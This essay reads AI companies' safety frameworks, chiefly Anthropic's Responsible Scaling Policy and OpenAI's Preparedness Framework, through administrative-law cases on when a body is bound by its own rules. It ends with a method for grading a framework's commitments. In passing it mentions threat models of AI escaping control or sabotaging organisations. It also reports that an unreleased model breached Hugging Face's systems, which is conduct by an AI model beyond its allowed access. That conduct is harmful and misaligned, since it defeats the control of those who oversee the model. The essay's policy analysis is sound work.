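# Judging AI Companies' Safety Frameworks as Rules They Write for Themselves

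## What AI safety frameworks are and what it means to limit discretion

An AI safety framework is a document in which a company that develops advanced AI models sets out how it will look for severe risks from those models and what it will do when it finds them. Such risks include a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping human control. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. Each company wrote its own framework and also interprets, applies and changes it.

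Public officials have long been in a similar position. When a statute leaves open how a tax office or parole board should use a power, the agency may write its own policy, and people then argue about whether it can depart from that policy. Administrative law, the body of law on how public bodies use their powers, has a long record of these arguments. Its key term is discretion, and it supplies many of the questions readers need to ask about a safety framework.

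### What a framework contains

Most frameworks centre on rules of the form "if a model can do X, then safeguard Y must be in place." For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers models that can help a novice (anyone with a basic technical background) make a known biological or chemical threat. If a model provides meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 already offered, OpenAI rates it "High" in that area. OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it releases a High model outside the company. It also requires security controls to protect things like the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, because anyone who has them can run the model.

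OpenAI labels the level above High "Critical". In biology, a model reaches it if, for instance, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. At this level, OpenAI commits to act even before a release, by halting further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

The rest of a framework makes the conditional usable, starting with the choice of which risks count. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It tracks a capability closely only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what older tools allowed, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. In 2025 three areas met these criteria: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. Persuasion did not, and OpenAI moved it out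 of the framework. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) puts no figure on catastrophic risk and relies on the plain meaning of the words. Its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, AI systems well placed to sabotage the organisations that depend on them, and the automation of research.

Some thresholds are much more exact than others. One test for OpenAI's Critical level in self-improvement is whether the model brings about a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. Other thresholds rely on terms that aren't quantified, such as "meaningful" help to a novice.

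Evaluations are tests of what a model can do. OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model before deployment, with indicative scores set in advance. It can add "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to draw out dangerous behaviour. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses and give it the best software tools available, because a determined attacker would try to get as much out of it as possible. Even then, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities. The scores go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across OpenAI, which considers all the evidence, not just the scores, when judging whether the model has crossed a threshold.

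A framework then sets out safeguards. A company can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, watch for users who get round the refusals, or give access only to people it trusts. It can also guard against a model that might cause harm on its own initiative by restricting what the model can access and having people or other AI systems oversee what it does. Anthropic now attaches two sets of measures to each threshold. One column of its table lists what the company plans to do itself, and another lists what it recommends for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to do if other companies don't. The "then" half of an if-then statement in its framework can therefore be either a plan or a recommendation, and a reader has to check which.

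A framework also names the people who make decisions. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the process. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decisions. They also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's management. Anthropic publishes each new version with a list of changes.

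### From one framework to twelve

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 19 September of that year, and OpenAI published its framework in December. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found twelve published frameworks by December 2025, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR checked each one for nine elements.

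| Element | Frameworks with it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 |
| Provision for updating the text | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests meant to draw out a model's full ability | 7 |

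All twelve companies included provisions for changing their frameworks, while eight set conditions for halting development. Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA had no capability thresholds, so their frameworks don't specify what level of capability would trigger their commitments. The counts also make some frameworks look stronger than they are, because METR recorded only whether each element was present, however weak. For example, xAI is among the nine companies with thresholds, though in the survey's excerpt it describes them as thresholds it "may utilize".

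The figures are also dated. METR counted Anthropic based on version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which summarized the original promise as one not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic completely rewrote the policy in version 3.0, released in February 2026, and gave up its commitment to keep that promise whatever its competitors do. When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) described the policy as a "voluntary framework".

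Four smaller revisions have followed, bringing the total to nine versions in a little over three years. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and is still listed as current on the policy page of Anthropic (2026), last updated on 2 December. Google DeepMind's framework was at version 3.0 when METR did its survey. OpenAI issued version 2 of the Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025 and announced in August 2026 that it would revise it. OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has its own risk tiers and does include harmful manipulation. Some laws now refer to such frameworks. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with one.

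### Discretion and three ways to limit it

Kenneth Culp Davis, an American scholar of administrative law, wrote *Discretionary Justice* (1969) about the large areas of government in which officials decide cases with few rules to guide them. Christie (1986) quotes his definition in *An Essay on Discretion*. An official has discretion when "the effective limits on his power leave him free to make a choice" between courses of action, including doing nothing.

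The word "effective" matters for safety frameworks because a policy sentence that its author can ignore without consequence leaves the author about as free as before. Inaction matters because much power is exercised by leaving things undone. A police officer who decides against an arrest has used discretion, and usually nobody reviews that decision. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has discretion over when to ask for a deep dive on a model whose automated test results suggest it may be near the Critical level, so it can also decide not to ask.

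Davis wanted to eliminate unnecessary discretion and control the rest, which had to remain because no rule-writer foresees every case. He distinguished three ways to do this: confining, structuring and checking. A welfare officer who hands out emergency grants will serve as the public-sector example for each.

Confining discretion means setting boundaries on it. If the department caps grants at $1,000 and limits them to households with no income, the officer can no longer give $5,000 to a friend with a salary. OpenAI's rule for High models confines release decisions in the same way. The leadership can still choose the launch date and the mix of safeguards, but the rule doesn't allow them to release a High model with no safeguards.

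Structuring governs how the officer chooses inside the boundary. The department might publish the factors that count and require written reasons, so that the next applicant can compare cases. Davis's tools for this were mostly forms of openness, such as open rules, open findings and open reasons. Anthropic's Risk Reports are a form of structuring. Anthropic commits to publishing one every three to six months, describing the threats its models pose and the measures it has in place, and explaining whether the benefits justify the remaining risks. A Risk Report prevents nothing on its own, but it requires the company to give its reasons in public, apart from redactions, so critics can examine them.

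Checking brings in a second decision-maker, such as a supervisor or tribunal that reads the welfare officer's file and can overturn the refusal. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a Risk Report by themselves. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it if the case for going ahead rests largely on marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little to the dangers other companies' models already pose. Anthropic also plans to have outside experts comment publicly on its reports, but this is a weaker check because the company can go ahead despite unfavourable comments.

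A company can rely on some of these controls more than others, and the balance can change over time. Early versions of the RSP listed specific safeguards for each level of danger. Anthropic now calls such lists "overly rigid" for future models and prefers to ask how a developer should be able to argue that a model is safe. In Davis's terms, the policy now confines discretion less and relies more on structuring and checking it. Whether that is a loss depends on how good the published reasons are and how independent the checkers are.

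### One party in every role

In welfare, a legislature usually creates a grant, a department writes the policy for it, and a tribunal or court decides whether an officer broke that policy. With a safety framework, the company fills all three roles. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgement calls on what the policy means, approves decisions under it and, with the chief executive, proposes amendments. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a doubtful case falls under the framework, and the leadership can reject the group's advice on safeguards.

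The same company makes money from lenient readings, because safeguards use computing power and staff time and delay products. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) put the overhead of its new monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing power spent on running the models it monitors, and reported that tighter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Anthropic concedes that work towards its safety goals can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". If "sufficient" has two fair readings and one of them lets a product ship this month, even people acting in good faith have a reason to find that reading persuasive.

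Anthropic played all four roles in a small case from October 2024. In a review on its updates page (Anthropic, 2026), the company reported that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline in its own RSP. It judged that this and a few other lapses posed minimal risk, and it extended the interval to six months in the next version, reasoning that rushing makes tests worse. The reason is sensible, and Anthropic disclosed the lapse itself, but the company also judged its own lapse and then relaxed the deadline it had missed.

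On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra, a model in development, might have Critical ability in cybersecurity. It was also dealing with another unreleased model's breach of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks, kept its largest planned run on hold and tightened security. In *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold. Two days later it released the model with what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly strengthened protections. OpenAI decided how much evidence justified slowing down, for how long, and when the safeguards were good enough. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was already rewriting the framework by mid-August.

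Companies can also use their discretion to be more cautious than their frameworks require. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Since April, Anthropic has stated explicitly in its RSP that it remains free to pause even when the policy does not require it. However, outsiders can count on a voluntary pause only for as long as the company wants to continue it.

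A more basic doubt is whether legal terms such as "discretion" apply to private companies at all. Christie argues that it makes sense to speak of discretion only when the person choosing is accountable to someone. He imagines a man who tells his friends for years that he will marry only a beautiful, intelligent and rich woman, and then marries someone with none of these qualities. His friends may think him irrational, but they cannot say that he abused his discretion, because he is not accountable to them. An AI company could likewise say that it announced some criteria, changed its mind, and owes outsiders no explanation.

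The comparison fails in two ways. First, the man's choice mostly affects himself, whereas the harms that frameworks address would fall largely on people who had no part in the decision. Second, the companies ask others to trust that they will follow their frameworks. OpenAI writes that it must answer for its framework both inside and outside the company, so that governments, other developers and the public "can trust in our adherence" to it. Because OpenAI has invited outsiders to rely on the framework, it cannot easily call it a private matter, though that does not settle whether outsiders can do anything about a breach.

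Written rules have some use even when nobody can enforce them. Christie retells a story about the 1961 football game between Syracuse and Notre Dame, in which the officials wrongly allowed Notre Dame a second try at a field goal after time had run out. Notre Dame won by two points and nobody could reverse the call, but because there was a rulebook, everyone could say that the call was wrong. A published framework likewise gives critics of an AI company a standard to cite, though it is less useful to them when the company can change it while it is supposed to be following it.

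An assessment of the frameworks can begin with the tests courts use to decide when a public body is bound by a policy it wrote itself. An assessor can use these tests to ask which terms in a framework leave a choice open, how firm the commitments are and what could justify an exception. The assessor can then examine the revisions, next the people who apply the text and whoever can review them, and then what the companies did when they came close to a threshold. The last step is to consider which legislators, regulators, investors and injured people outside the companies might be able to impose consequences for a breach.

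## When a public body is bound by a policy it wrote itself

American courts require an agency to follow a rule it wrote voluntarily until it changes that rule. English courts hold a public body to its published policy unless it has a good reason to depart from it, and they expect the body to stay open to exceptions. Neither set of doctrines applies directly to Anthropic or OpenAI. But the distinctions in them are useful for reading a safety framework, because the judges who developed them were often dealing with officials who had written a policy, applied it and then found it inconvenient.

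### Bound until the rule changes

Lawyers call the American rule the Accardi principle, after the U.S. Supreme Court's *Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954). Joseph Accardi had entered the United States from Canada in 1932 without a visa, and he admitted that the government could deport him. Congress had given the Attorney General discretion to suspend some deportations. By regulation, the Attorney General had passed that discretion to the Board of Immigration Appeals and directed it to use its own judgement, though he appointed its members and could remove them at will. Accardi alleged that in 1952, before the Board ruled on his case, the Attorney General circulated a confidential list of a hundred "unsavory characters" he wanted to deport, including Accardi.

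Five of the nine justices held that Accardi should have a chance to prove this. As long as the regulation stood, they reasoned, the Attorney General had no right to bypass the Board or tell it what to decide. He could have amended the regulation, or ordered the Board to send him the case and then decided it himself. Justice Jackson, dissenting, saw no real difference between taking over the case and telling the Board what to decide, because the Board was part of the Attorney General's own staff and its opinion was "only advisory".

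An AI company's leaders have much the same relationship with their safety staff. OpenAI's leadership can reject the advice of its Safety Advisory Group. If the leaders instead let the group know in advance what advice they want, they may reach the same result, but the recommendation is no longer the group's own.

That kind of pressure is hard to prove. Accardi got his hearing, but he lost in the U.S. Supreme Court in *Shaughnessy v. Accardi* (1955). The majority accepted testimony that there had been no list as such, that only one Board member definitely knew the Attorney General's deportation programme covered Accardi, and that nobody in the department had approached the members about him. An appeals court had concluded that the Attorney General's public statements influenced the Board unconsciously, but the majority called this speculation. Justice Black replied in dissent that the Attorney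 General could dismiss the members at will and received daily progress reports on the programme. He also thought it bad practice to settle the matter by asking officials what had gone on in their own minds. In a company, too, most of the witnesses would be employees, so it helps to know beforehand who can dismiss the people giving the advice.

Later cases extended the principle to more powerful officials. In *Service v. Dulles* (1957), the U.S. Supreme Court set aside the dismissal of a Foreign Service officer because the Secretary of State had ignored his department's own regulations, which required him to consider the complete file first.

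The best-known case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Nixon* (1974), which arose from Watergate. Acting Attorney General Robert Bork had issued a regulation giving a Special Prosecutor power to contest claims of executive privilege, the president's asserted right to keep communications confidential. When the prosecutor subpoenaed White House tapes, President Nixon's lawyers argued that courts had no role in a dispute between two officers of the executive branch. The Court answered that the Attorney General could in theory amend or revoke the regulation, but that it bound the executive branch until he did. The Court also noted an unusual safeguard in the regulation, which barred the president from removing the prosecutor without a consensus among eight congressional leaders.

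Most self-written rules have no such outside restriction on changing them, and "until it changes the rule" is a weak limit on an author who can change the rule overnight. But that limit does fix the standard for judging a particular decision. OpenAI was already rewriting its Preparedness Framework when it released Astra in September 2026. An assessor should judge that release by the text in force on the day, even if OpenAI already thought it outdated. Likewise, Anthropic's late evaluations in 2024 still broke a three-month deadline, even though Anthropic later adopted a six-month interval.

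### Which documents bind, and whom they protect

Agencies announce limits on themselves in everything from press releases to formal regulations, and courts do not enforce all of them. According to *Agency Self-Regulation* (Magill, 2009), courts will generally hold an agency to a "legislative rule", which the agency makes under power from Congress, usually after publishing a draft and inviting comments. It is hard to predict whether courts will enforce less formal policies, as three cases about staff manuals show.

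In *Morton v. Ruiz* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the Ruizes, a Native American couple whom the Bureau of Indian Affairs had refused general assistance, a welfare benefit. The couple lived a few miles from their reservation, and the Bureau's manual restricted the benefit to people living on one. The Bureau had never published that restriction, although the same manual required it to publish eligibility rules. It had also told Congress, when asking for money, that the programme served people living near reservations. The justices wrote that where individuals' rights are at stake, it is "incumbent upon agencies to follow their own procedures", even if these are stricter than the law requires.

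A safety framework would have an equivalent problem if staff used a working definition that outsiders never saw. OpenAI's threshold for biology depends on whether a model gives a novice "meaningful" help. If OpenAI's evaluators privately understood that word much more narrowly than an ordinary reader would, the published threshold would be a poor guide to what the company does.

In *United States v. Caceres* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled by seven votes to two that prosecutors could use secret recordings, although the government did not contest that tax agents had breached the manual of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) by making them. Caceres had offered an agent $500 to settle an audit in his favour. The manual required agents to get approval from the Justice Department before secretly recording a face-to-face conversation, unless they had less than 48 hours to get it. Agents recorded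 two meetings on emergency approval from inside the IRS. Two lower courts had excluded the tapes after finding that the emergencies came from "government-created scheduling problems".

The majority gave several reasons. Neither the Constitution nor any statute required the approval rule. Caceres had not relied on it, since he did not know anyone was recording him. The Justice Department would have approved the recordings if the request had arrived sooner. And Caceres wanted a criminal court to exclude evidence, which is a different remedy from annulling an agency's decision.

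Justice Marshall objected in dissent that the argument about reliance would let an agency escape its own rules by consistently ignoring them, because nobody can reasonably rely on a rule that officials generally ignore. He also thought there was no real emergency. Caceres had told the agent, "I'll arrange my schedule to your convenience", and the agent could have picked a later date.

Both of Marshall's points are relevant to AI companies. Someone harmed in a cyberattack that a model made possible has probably never read the developer's framework, so a test based on reliance would leave out most of the people the framework is supposed to protect. And an exception for urgent circumstances is worth little if the company can create the urgency, for example by announcing a launch date before its tests are finished.

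In *Schweiker v. Hansen* (1981), a Social Security official wrongly told Ann Hansen that she did not qualify for a benefit. He also did not suggest that she apply in writing, though the agency's claims manual instructed staff to do so in doubtful cases. The mistake cost her up to a year of back payments. The Supreme Court refused to make up the loss because the thirteen-volume manual was an internal handbook without legal force. Hansen had a more sympathetic case than Caceres, but she was asking for money under a statute that required an application, and staff instructions could not change that requirement.

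Agencies can sometimes relax even their formal rules. Magill describes *American Farm Lines v. Black Ball Freight Service* (1970), in which the Supreme Court let agencies relax procedural rules that exist only for the orderly conduct of business, unless doing so causes someone substantial prejudice. Anthropic took roughly this approach in 2024 when it overran a testing deadline by three days and judged the risk minimal. The approach is fair for rules that only keep business orderly, but whether a testing deadline is such a rule depends on what the untested model might have been able to do in the meantime, and outsiders had to rely mainly on what Anthropic said about that.

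### Whether enforcement discourages rules

The majority in *Caceres* had another worry that matters for anyone who wants to hold companies to their frameworks. The IRS had written its recording rules voluntarily and could withdraw them. The justices feared that if courts punished every breach, the result might be "fewer and less protective regulations". A footnote quoted an older treatise in which Cooper raised a related fear, that agencies would protect themselves by making rules "so vague in nature as to make it impossible to show a violation".

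Marshall answered that the majority had no evidence for this and that the available evidence suggested the opposite. Since 1967 the IRS had required its agents to give suspects certain warnings that the law did not demand. It had kept that rule even though appeals courts repeatedly threw out statements that agents took in breach of it. Marshall also did not share the majority's confidence in internal discipline. An audit in 1974 found that 18 agents had improperly monitored conversations in the previous year. The IRS dismissed or demoted none of them, and it suspended only one, for five days, who had been monitoring his home telephone for personal reasons.

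On the facts before the Court, Marshall had the stronger argument. But the IRS was in an unusual position. It had adopted its recording rules after a Senate inquiry exposed illegal wiretapping, and it had repeatedly persuaded Congress not to legislate. It could hardly drop the rules without inviting a statute, and Marshall argued that rules meant to replace legislation deserve similar force. His argument applies to AI frameworks to the extent that they have persuaded governments not to legislate. A company has less reason to keep a rule that embarrasses it if no legislature is ready to act when the rule is dropped.

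Anthropic's missed deadline is weak evidence for the majority's worry, because no court was enforcing the rule when the company relaxed it. The company's stated reason may fully explain the change, but publicity alone may also make a company soften a precise promise.

Critics risk rewarding vagueness. In the frameworks METR surveyed, Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA had set no capability thresholds, so nobody could accuse them of ignoring one. A scorecard that only counted breaches would rank them above a company that set exact deadlines and missed one by three days.

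### Binding rules and statements of policy

American agencies can avoid making a binding rule by issuing a statement of policy. In *Pacific Gas and Electric v. Federal Power Commission* (1974), the commission had announced which customers it thought pipelines should serve first during a gas shortage. It had not consulted the public, which a binding rule would have required. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., accepted this because the commission had only said what it hoped to do in future cases. But whenever the commission applied its policy to a particular pipeline, it would have to defend the policy as if it had never issued the statement.

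In *Community Nutrition Institute v. Young* (1987), the same appeals court reached the opposite result. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had told corn producers that it would not prosecute over shipments containing up to 20 parts per billion of aflatoxin, a poison produced by mould. A consumer group sued. The FDA called the figure guidance, but the court looked at how the agency had written and used it, including its practice of making producers seek exceptions. The court concluded that the FDA had bound itself and should have consulted the public first. The FDA then declared that such limits did not bind it. This modestly supports the worry in *Caceres*, because the court had attached a burden to firm commitments and so given the agency a reason to make less firm ones.

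Gillian Metzger and Kevin Stack criticise this part of the law in *Internal Administrative Law* (2017). They argue that an agency's internal instructions, procedures and lines of authority are a form of law, because officials treat them as binding, and that courts should avoid discouraging agencies from using them to control their staff. On this view, a policy that no outsider can enforce may still limit what an organisation does, as long as people inside it can expect consequences for ignoring the policy.

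A policy can also be firmer in practice than its wording suggests. Nicholas Parrillo interviewed 135 people in agencies, industry and advocacy groups for *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019). He found that many firms treated officially optional guidance as compulsory, particularly when they needed an agency's approval for a product or dealt with the same officials year after year. Officials were often rigid too, usually less from bad faith than because granting one firm an exception takes time and leads other firms to ask why they did not get one.

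Much of the pressure that kept the agencies Parrillo studied consistent came from the people they regulated. An AI company applying its own framework has no applicants demanding equal treatment. Its exceptions benefit itself, and its rivals may welcome them. Soft wording in a framework therefore deserves less benefit of the doubt than soft wording from an agency. For example, xAI describes thresholds that it "may utilize", and a reader would need to see a record of xAI using them before treating them as commitments.

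The *Pacific Gas* case suggests another test. A company that calls its framework flexible guidance may depart from the text, but it cannot then cite compliance as sufficient proof that a release was safe. It has to defend each release on its merits.

### English law on exceptions and promises

English law first limits how rigidly a public body may apply its own policy. Parliament had given a government department discretion to make grants to firms that bought new equipment, and the department decided not to pay for any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971), the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, upheld the department's refusal to pay. Lord Reid accepted that a department with many similar applications may develop a policy so precise that it amounts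 to a rule, as long as it is "willing to listen to anyone with something new to say". A department that refuses to listen "fetters" its discretion, which is unlawful because Parliament asked it to exercise judgement.

Most critics of AI companies want firmer commitments from them, but fettering becomes a concern when a company treats its listed tests as the only measure of a model's safety. A model could stay below every threshold for biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement and still be dangerous in a way the company did not foresee. Staff who noticed the danger would need someone senior willing to listen.

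English courts require a public body to follow its published policy unless it has good reason not to. Between 2006 and 2008 the Home Office had a published policy that favoured releasing foreign prisoners at the end of their sentences while it arranged to deport them, but it detained nearly all of them under a secret policy. The UK Supreme Court held in *Lumba* (2011) that this was unlawful, and that people are entitled to know a public body's policy so that they can argue their case under it. The claimants received only nominal damages because the Home Office could and would have detained them lawfully anyway.

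*Mandalia* (2015) shows that the person affected need not have known about the policy. A student applying to extend his visa had to prove that he had held enough money for 28 consecutive days, but his bank statements covered only 22. Home Office instructions told staff to ask for missing evidence in such cases, but they refused his application without asking. The Supreme Court held the refusal unlawful even though he had not known about the instructions. His lack of reliance on them therefore did not matter, whereas it had counted against Caceres. The English approach is the better model for safety frameworks because it requires the body that wrote a policy to explain a departure from it, and does not require victims to show that they had read the policy.

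A specific promise can bind a public body more tightly than a general policy. In 1993 a health authority moved Pamela Coughlan and a few other severely disabled patients to a new facility and promised that it would be their home for life. Five years later the authority decided to close it because of the cost. The Court of Appeal ruled in *Coughlan* (1999) that breaking the promise would be so unfair that it would be an abuse of power, since no overriding public interest justified it. The judges stressed how few people had received the promise and how much it mattered to them. An AI company's general statement to the world is very different from that promise. An undertaking to a particular government, or to an outside tester who agreed to something in return, would be more similar.

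### Why anyone would write rules for themselves

The literature on agencies gives several reasons besides public relations for a body to write its own rules. Davis, the scholar who proposed confining, structuring and checking discretion, was most concerned about police, prosecutors and parole boards, whose decisions rarely reach a court. He wanted these officials to write their own rules because legislatures had not written rules for them. In his 1969 review of *Discretionary Justice*, Remington explained that Davis believed every type of decision has an optimum point between strict rules and complete freedom, and that the task of research is to find it.

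The programme's weakness is that it depends on officials' willingness. Havighurst (1972), in his *Foreword* to a symposium on Davis's book, noted that Davis often proposed no legal remedy and seemed to be "appealing to administrators' better instincts". Havighurst agreed that outside law cannot correct every abuse, but doubted that bureaucrats were any less self-interested than other people.

Magill studied agencies that limit their own options even when no statute, court or president requires it, and shows that self-interest alone can lead them to do so. The US Attorneys' Manual, for example, generally bars federal prosecutors from trying someone again after a state prosecution over the same events, though the Constitution would allow it. One reason for such rules is that the head of a large agency cannot personally make thousands of decisions a month and needs written instructions to control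 how inspectors and hearing officers make them.

An agency may also bind itself to persuade outsiders to rely on it. A government that wants investment has to promise not to seize the investors' property later, but it will have the power and perhaps the motive to do so. The promise becomes believable if somebody else can enforce it. An agency that writes a limit on itself into a legislative rule invites courts to enforce that limit, sometimes in matters where they would otherwise have no say. In one case Magill describes, a federal court said it would normally have left the recognition of Native American tribes to the executive branch, but it reviewed a refusal to recognize one because the Interior Department had published criteria that judges could apply.

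Agencies also use rules to protect a policy from other people in government. Outgoing leaders can make their choices harder to undo, for instance by requiring several officials to agree to any change. An agency under pressure from the White House to grant a favour can reply that its own regulation forbids it, and Magill suggests that the agency may welcome this constraint. Nou (2013), in *Agency Self-Insulation Under Presidential Review*, describes how agencies use related tactics, including the timing of rules and the choice of form, to make it harder for a president to review and reverse them. Magill adds that self-imposed rules can help an agency build up information and a reputation it needs to do its job.

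These motives fit AI companies reasonably well. Managers need thousands of employees to apply the same safety standards. Customers and governments are more likely to trust a company that has committed itself in public. A safety team that expects pressure to ship a product may want a written rule to point to, much as an agency points to its regulations when a politician pressures it. Founders who worry about what their successors might do, or what they might do themselves if a rival were catching up, have a reason to make a policy hard to change.

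None of this makes the resulting rule effective. Magill's account of reliance depends on an outside enforcer, and she cites the political theorist Jon Elster on the Chinese government of the 1980s, whose promises to limit itself lacked credibility because nobody could hold it to them. She also stresses the burden of changing course. A US agency that amends a rule must be ready to give a court the reasons it had at the time, not explanations its lawyers thought of later. *FCC v. Fox* (2009) concerns how much explanation a change of policy needs. By contrast, an AI company can amend its framework with a board vote and a blog post, or with less.

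### Whether the doctrines carry over to companies

The strongest objection to applying any of this to companies comes from the legal basis of the Accardi principle, which is disputed. Marshall thought the principle rested on due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. Thomas Merrill, whose 2006 study of the principle Magill draws on, argues that it rests on the legal force of regulations. In his view, an agency must obey its rule for the same reason everybody else must, which is that Congress gave the agency power to make law and the agency used it. If Merrill is right, the principle does not apply to a company's policy, because no legislature gave Anthropic power to make law and so its framework lacks that force.

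A broader account of the rule of law is similarly hard to apply to AI companies. *An Administrative Jurisprudence* sets out five demands on agencies: legal authority for what they do, notice to those affected, reasons, coherence and fair procedure. Legal authority is especially important for agencies because all their power is delegated. Private companies, by contrast, may do whatever the law does not forbid, and they need no statute to train a model. The essay argues for notice on the ground that people must be able to plan around the obligations agencies impose on them, but a safety framework imposes obligations only on the company that wrote it.

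Unlike the FDA, AI companies also have competitors. If a company stops work because its framework requires it to, a less careful competitor may take its customers and its lead, and the public may end up no safer.

The point about rivals is a serious argument about what a framework should contain, but a poor one for departing from a framework without saying so. A company that would abandon a safeguard if its competitors did can write that condition into the text, as Anthropic has done with some of its recommendations. If the situation changes unexpectedly, the company can amend the text publicly before it acts, as the Accardi principle has always allowed agencies to do.

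Rules about official power matter largely because officials can do things to people without their agreement. AI developers can too, even though they do not exercise delegated legal power. The companies have also chosen the standard themselves. In *Caceres*, Marshall complained that the government had abandoned "the standards by which it professes its action to be judged", and that criticism applies to a software company as much as to a tax office.

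A company whose public promises mislead investors or customers can face liability under private law and consumer protection law. But such promises do not lead a court to set aside a decision because it broke the rule, which is what matters most in Magill's account. Most frameworks are therefore at the weak end of her scale, where superiors may discipline staff for a breach but outsiders cannot compel the organisation to comply. A statute can move a framework towards the stronger end, as California has begun to do by requiring large developers to follow their own frameworks.

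So the legal duty does not carry over, and neither do the rules about who may sue, when an agency must consult the public or what a court can annul. What remains are the tests that judges used to find out whether a self-written policy was limiting anyone. Put as questions about a safety framework, in the order an assessor would need them, they are:

1. Does the sentence commit the company to something, or does it describe a hope, a plan or advice to others? If the wording is soft, has the company's practice been firmer?
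2. Whom does the provision protect, and could those people find out about a breach?
3. Do staff apply the published text, or an unpublished standard that differs from it?
4. When the company makes an exception, does it give a good reason at the time, and did it create the circumstances it relies on?
5. Will the company consider a serious danger that its listed thresholds do not cover?
6. Which version was in force when the company made the decision, and did any amendment come before or after the conduct it excused?
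7. What does it cost the company to change the text, and does anyone outside management have to agree?
8. Did the people named in the framework make the decision themselves, and who can dismiss them?
9. Who outside the company can require it to comply, or make it pay for a breach?

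## Reading a framework for the choices it leaves open

An assessor's first job is to find which sentences in a framework commit the company to anything. A twenty-page framework contains dozens of statements about what the company does, will do or might do. For each one, the assessor notes how strong the verb is, what triggers the commitment, what the company then has to do, and who decides what the unclear words mean.

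### Listing and grading the commitments

The list should include every sentence in which the company describes its own conduct, along with any footnote or appendix that qualifies it. OpenAI's framework, for example, has an appendix of safeguards against misuse, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests and checking users' identities. But OpenAI presents these as illustrations and warns readers not to treat them as a definitive list. Someone who left out that warning would wrongly count about a dozen safeguards as promises.

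The next step is to grade the verbs. Four grades are enough for most purposes.

| Grade | Typical wording | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Firm | "must", "will", "require" | Anthropic will publish a Risk Report every three to six months |
| Expected | "expect" | Anthropic expects to keep meeting certain criteria on weapons but gives no guarantee |
| Attempted | "aim", "strive", "work toward" | Anthropic will aim to minimise redactions in its Risk Reports |
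| Optional | "may", "could", "consider" | OpenAI may ask outside experts to help it assess risks |

Companies often follow "will" with words that weaken the commitment. A company that says it "will aim" or "will strive" to do something promises only to try, so these phrases mean the same as "aim". OpenAI writes that it will work with outsiders to stress-test its safeguards if it deems that a launch warrants it and good testing is available. Since OpenAI decides what the launch warrants, this "will" amounts to "may". Anthropic promises either to keep to the safeguards it describes in a Risk Report or to track and report noteworthy departures from them. This promise is firm, but Anthropic can keep it by changing the safeguards and reporting the change.

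A framework can also use a firm verb but be vague about what it requires. OpenAI's central rule for models it rates High is that they "must have safeguards that sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release. The rule requires safeguards, but the word "sufficiently" leaves their quality to OpenAI's judgement.

### Triggers, consequences and interpreters

A trigger is most useful to outsiders when they can observe it. Anyone can check whether six months have passed since Anthropic's last Risk Report. Anthropic also promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any model it has publicly analysed. Outsiders can't observe when Anthropic makes that determination, so they can't tell when the 30 days start. If its staff took three months to reach that conclusion, the company could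 still publish on time.

OpenAI's trigger for a High rating can be partly checked, because setting test scores in advance makes it harder to adjust the standard to suit a result. But the framework does not list the scores, and they do not determine the rating on their own.

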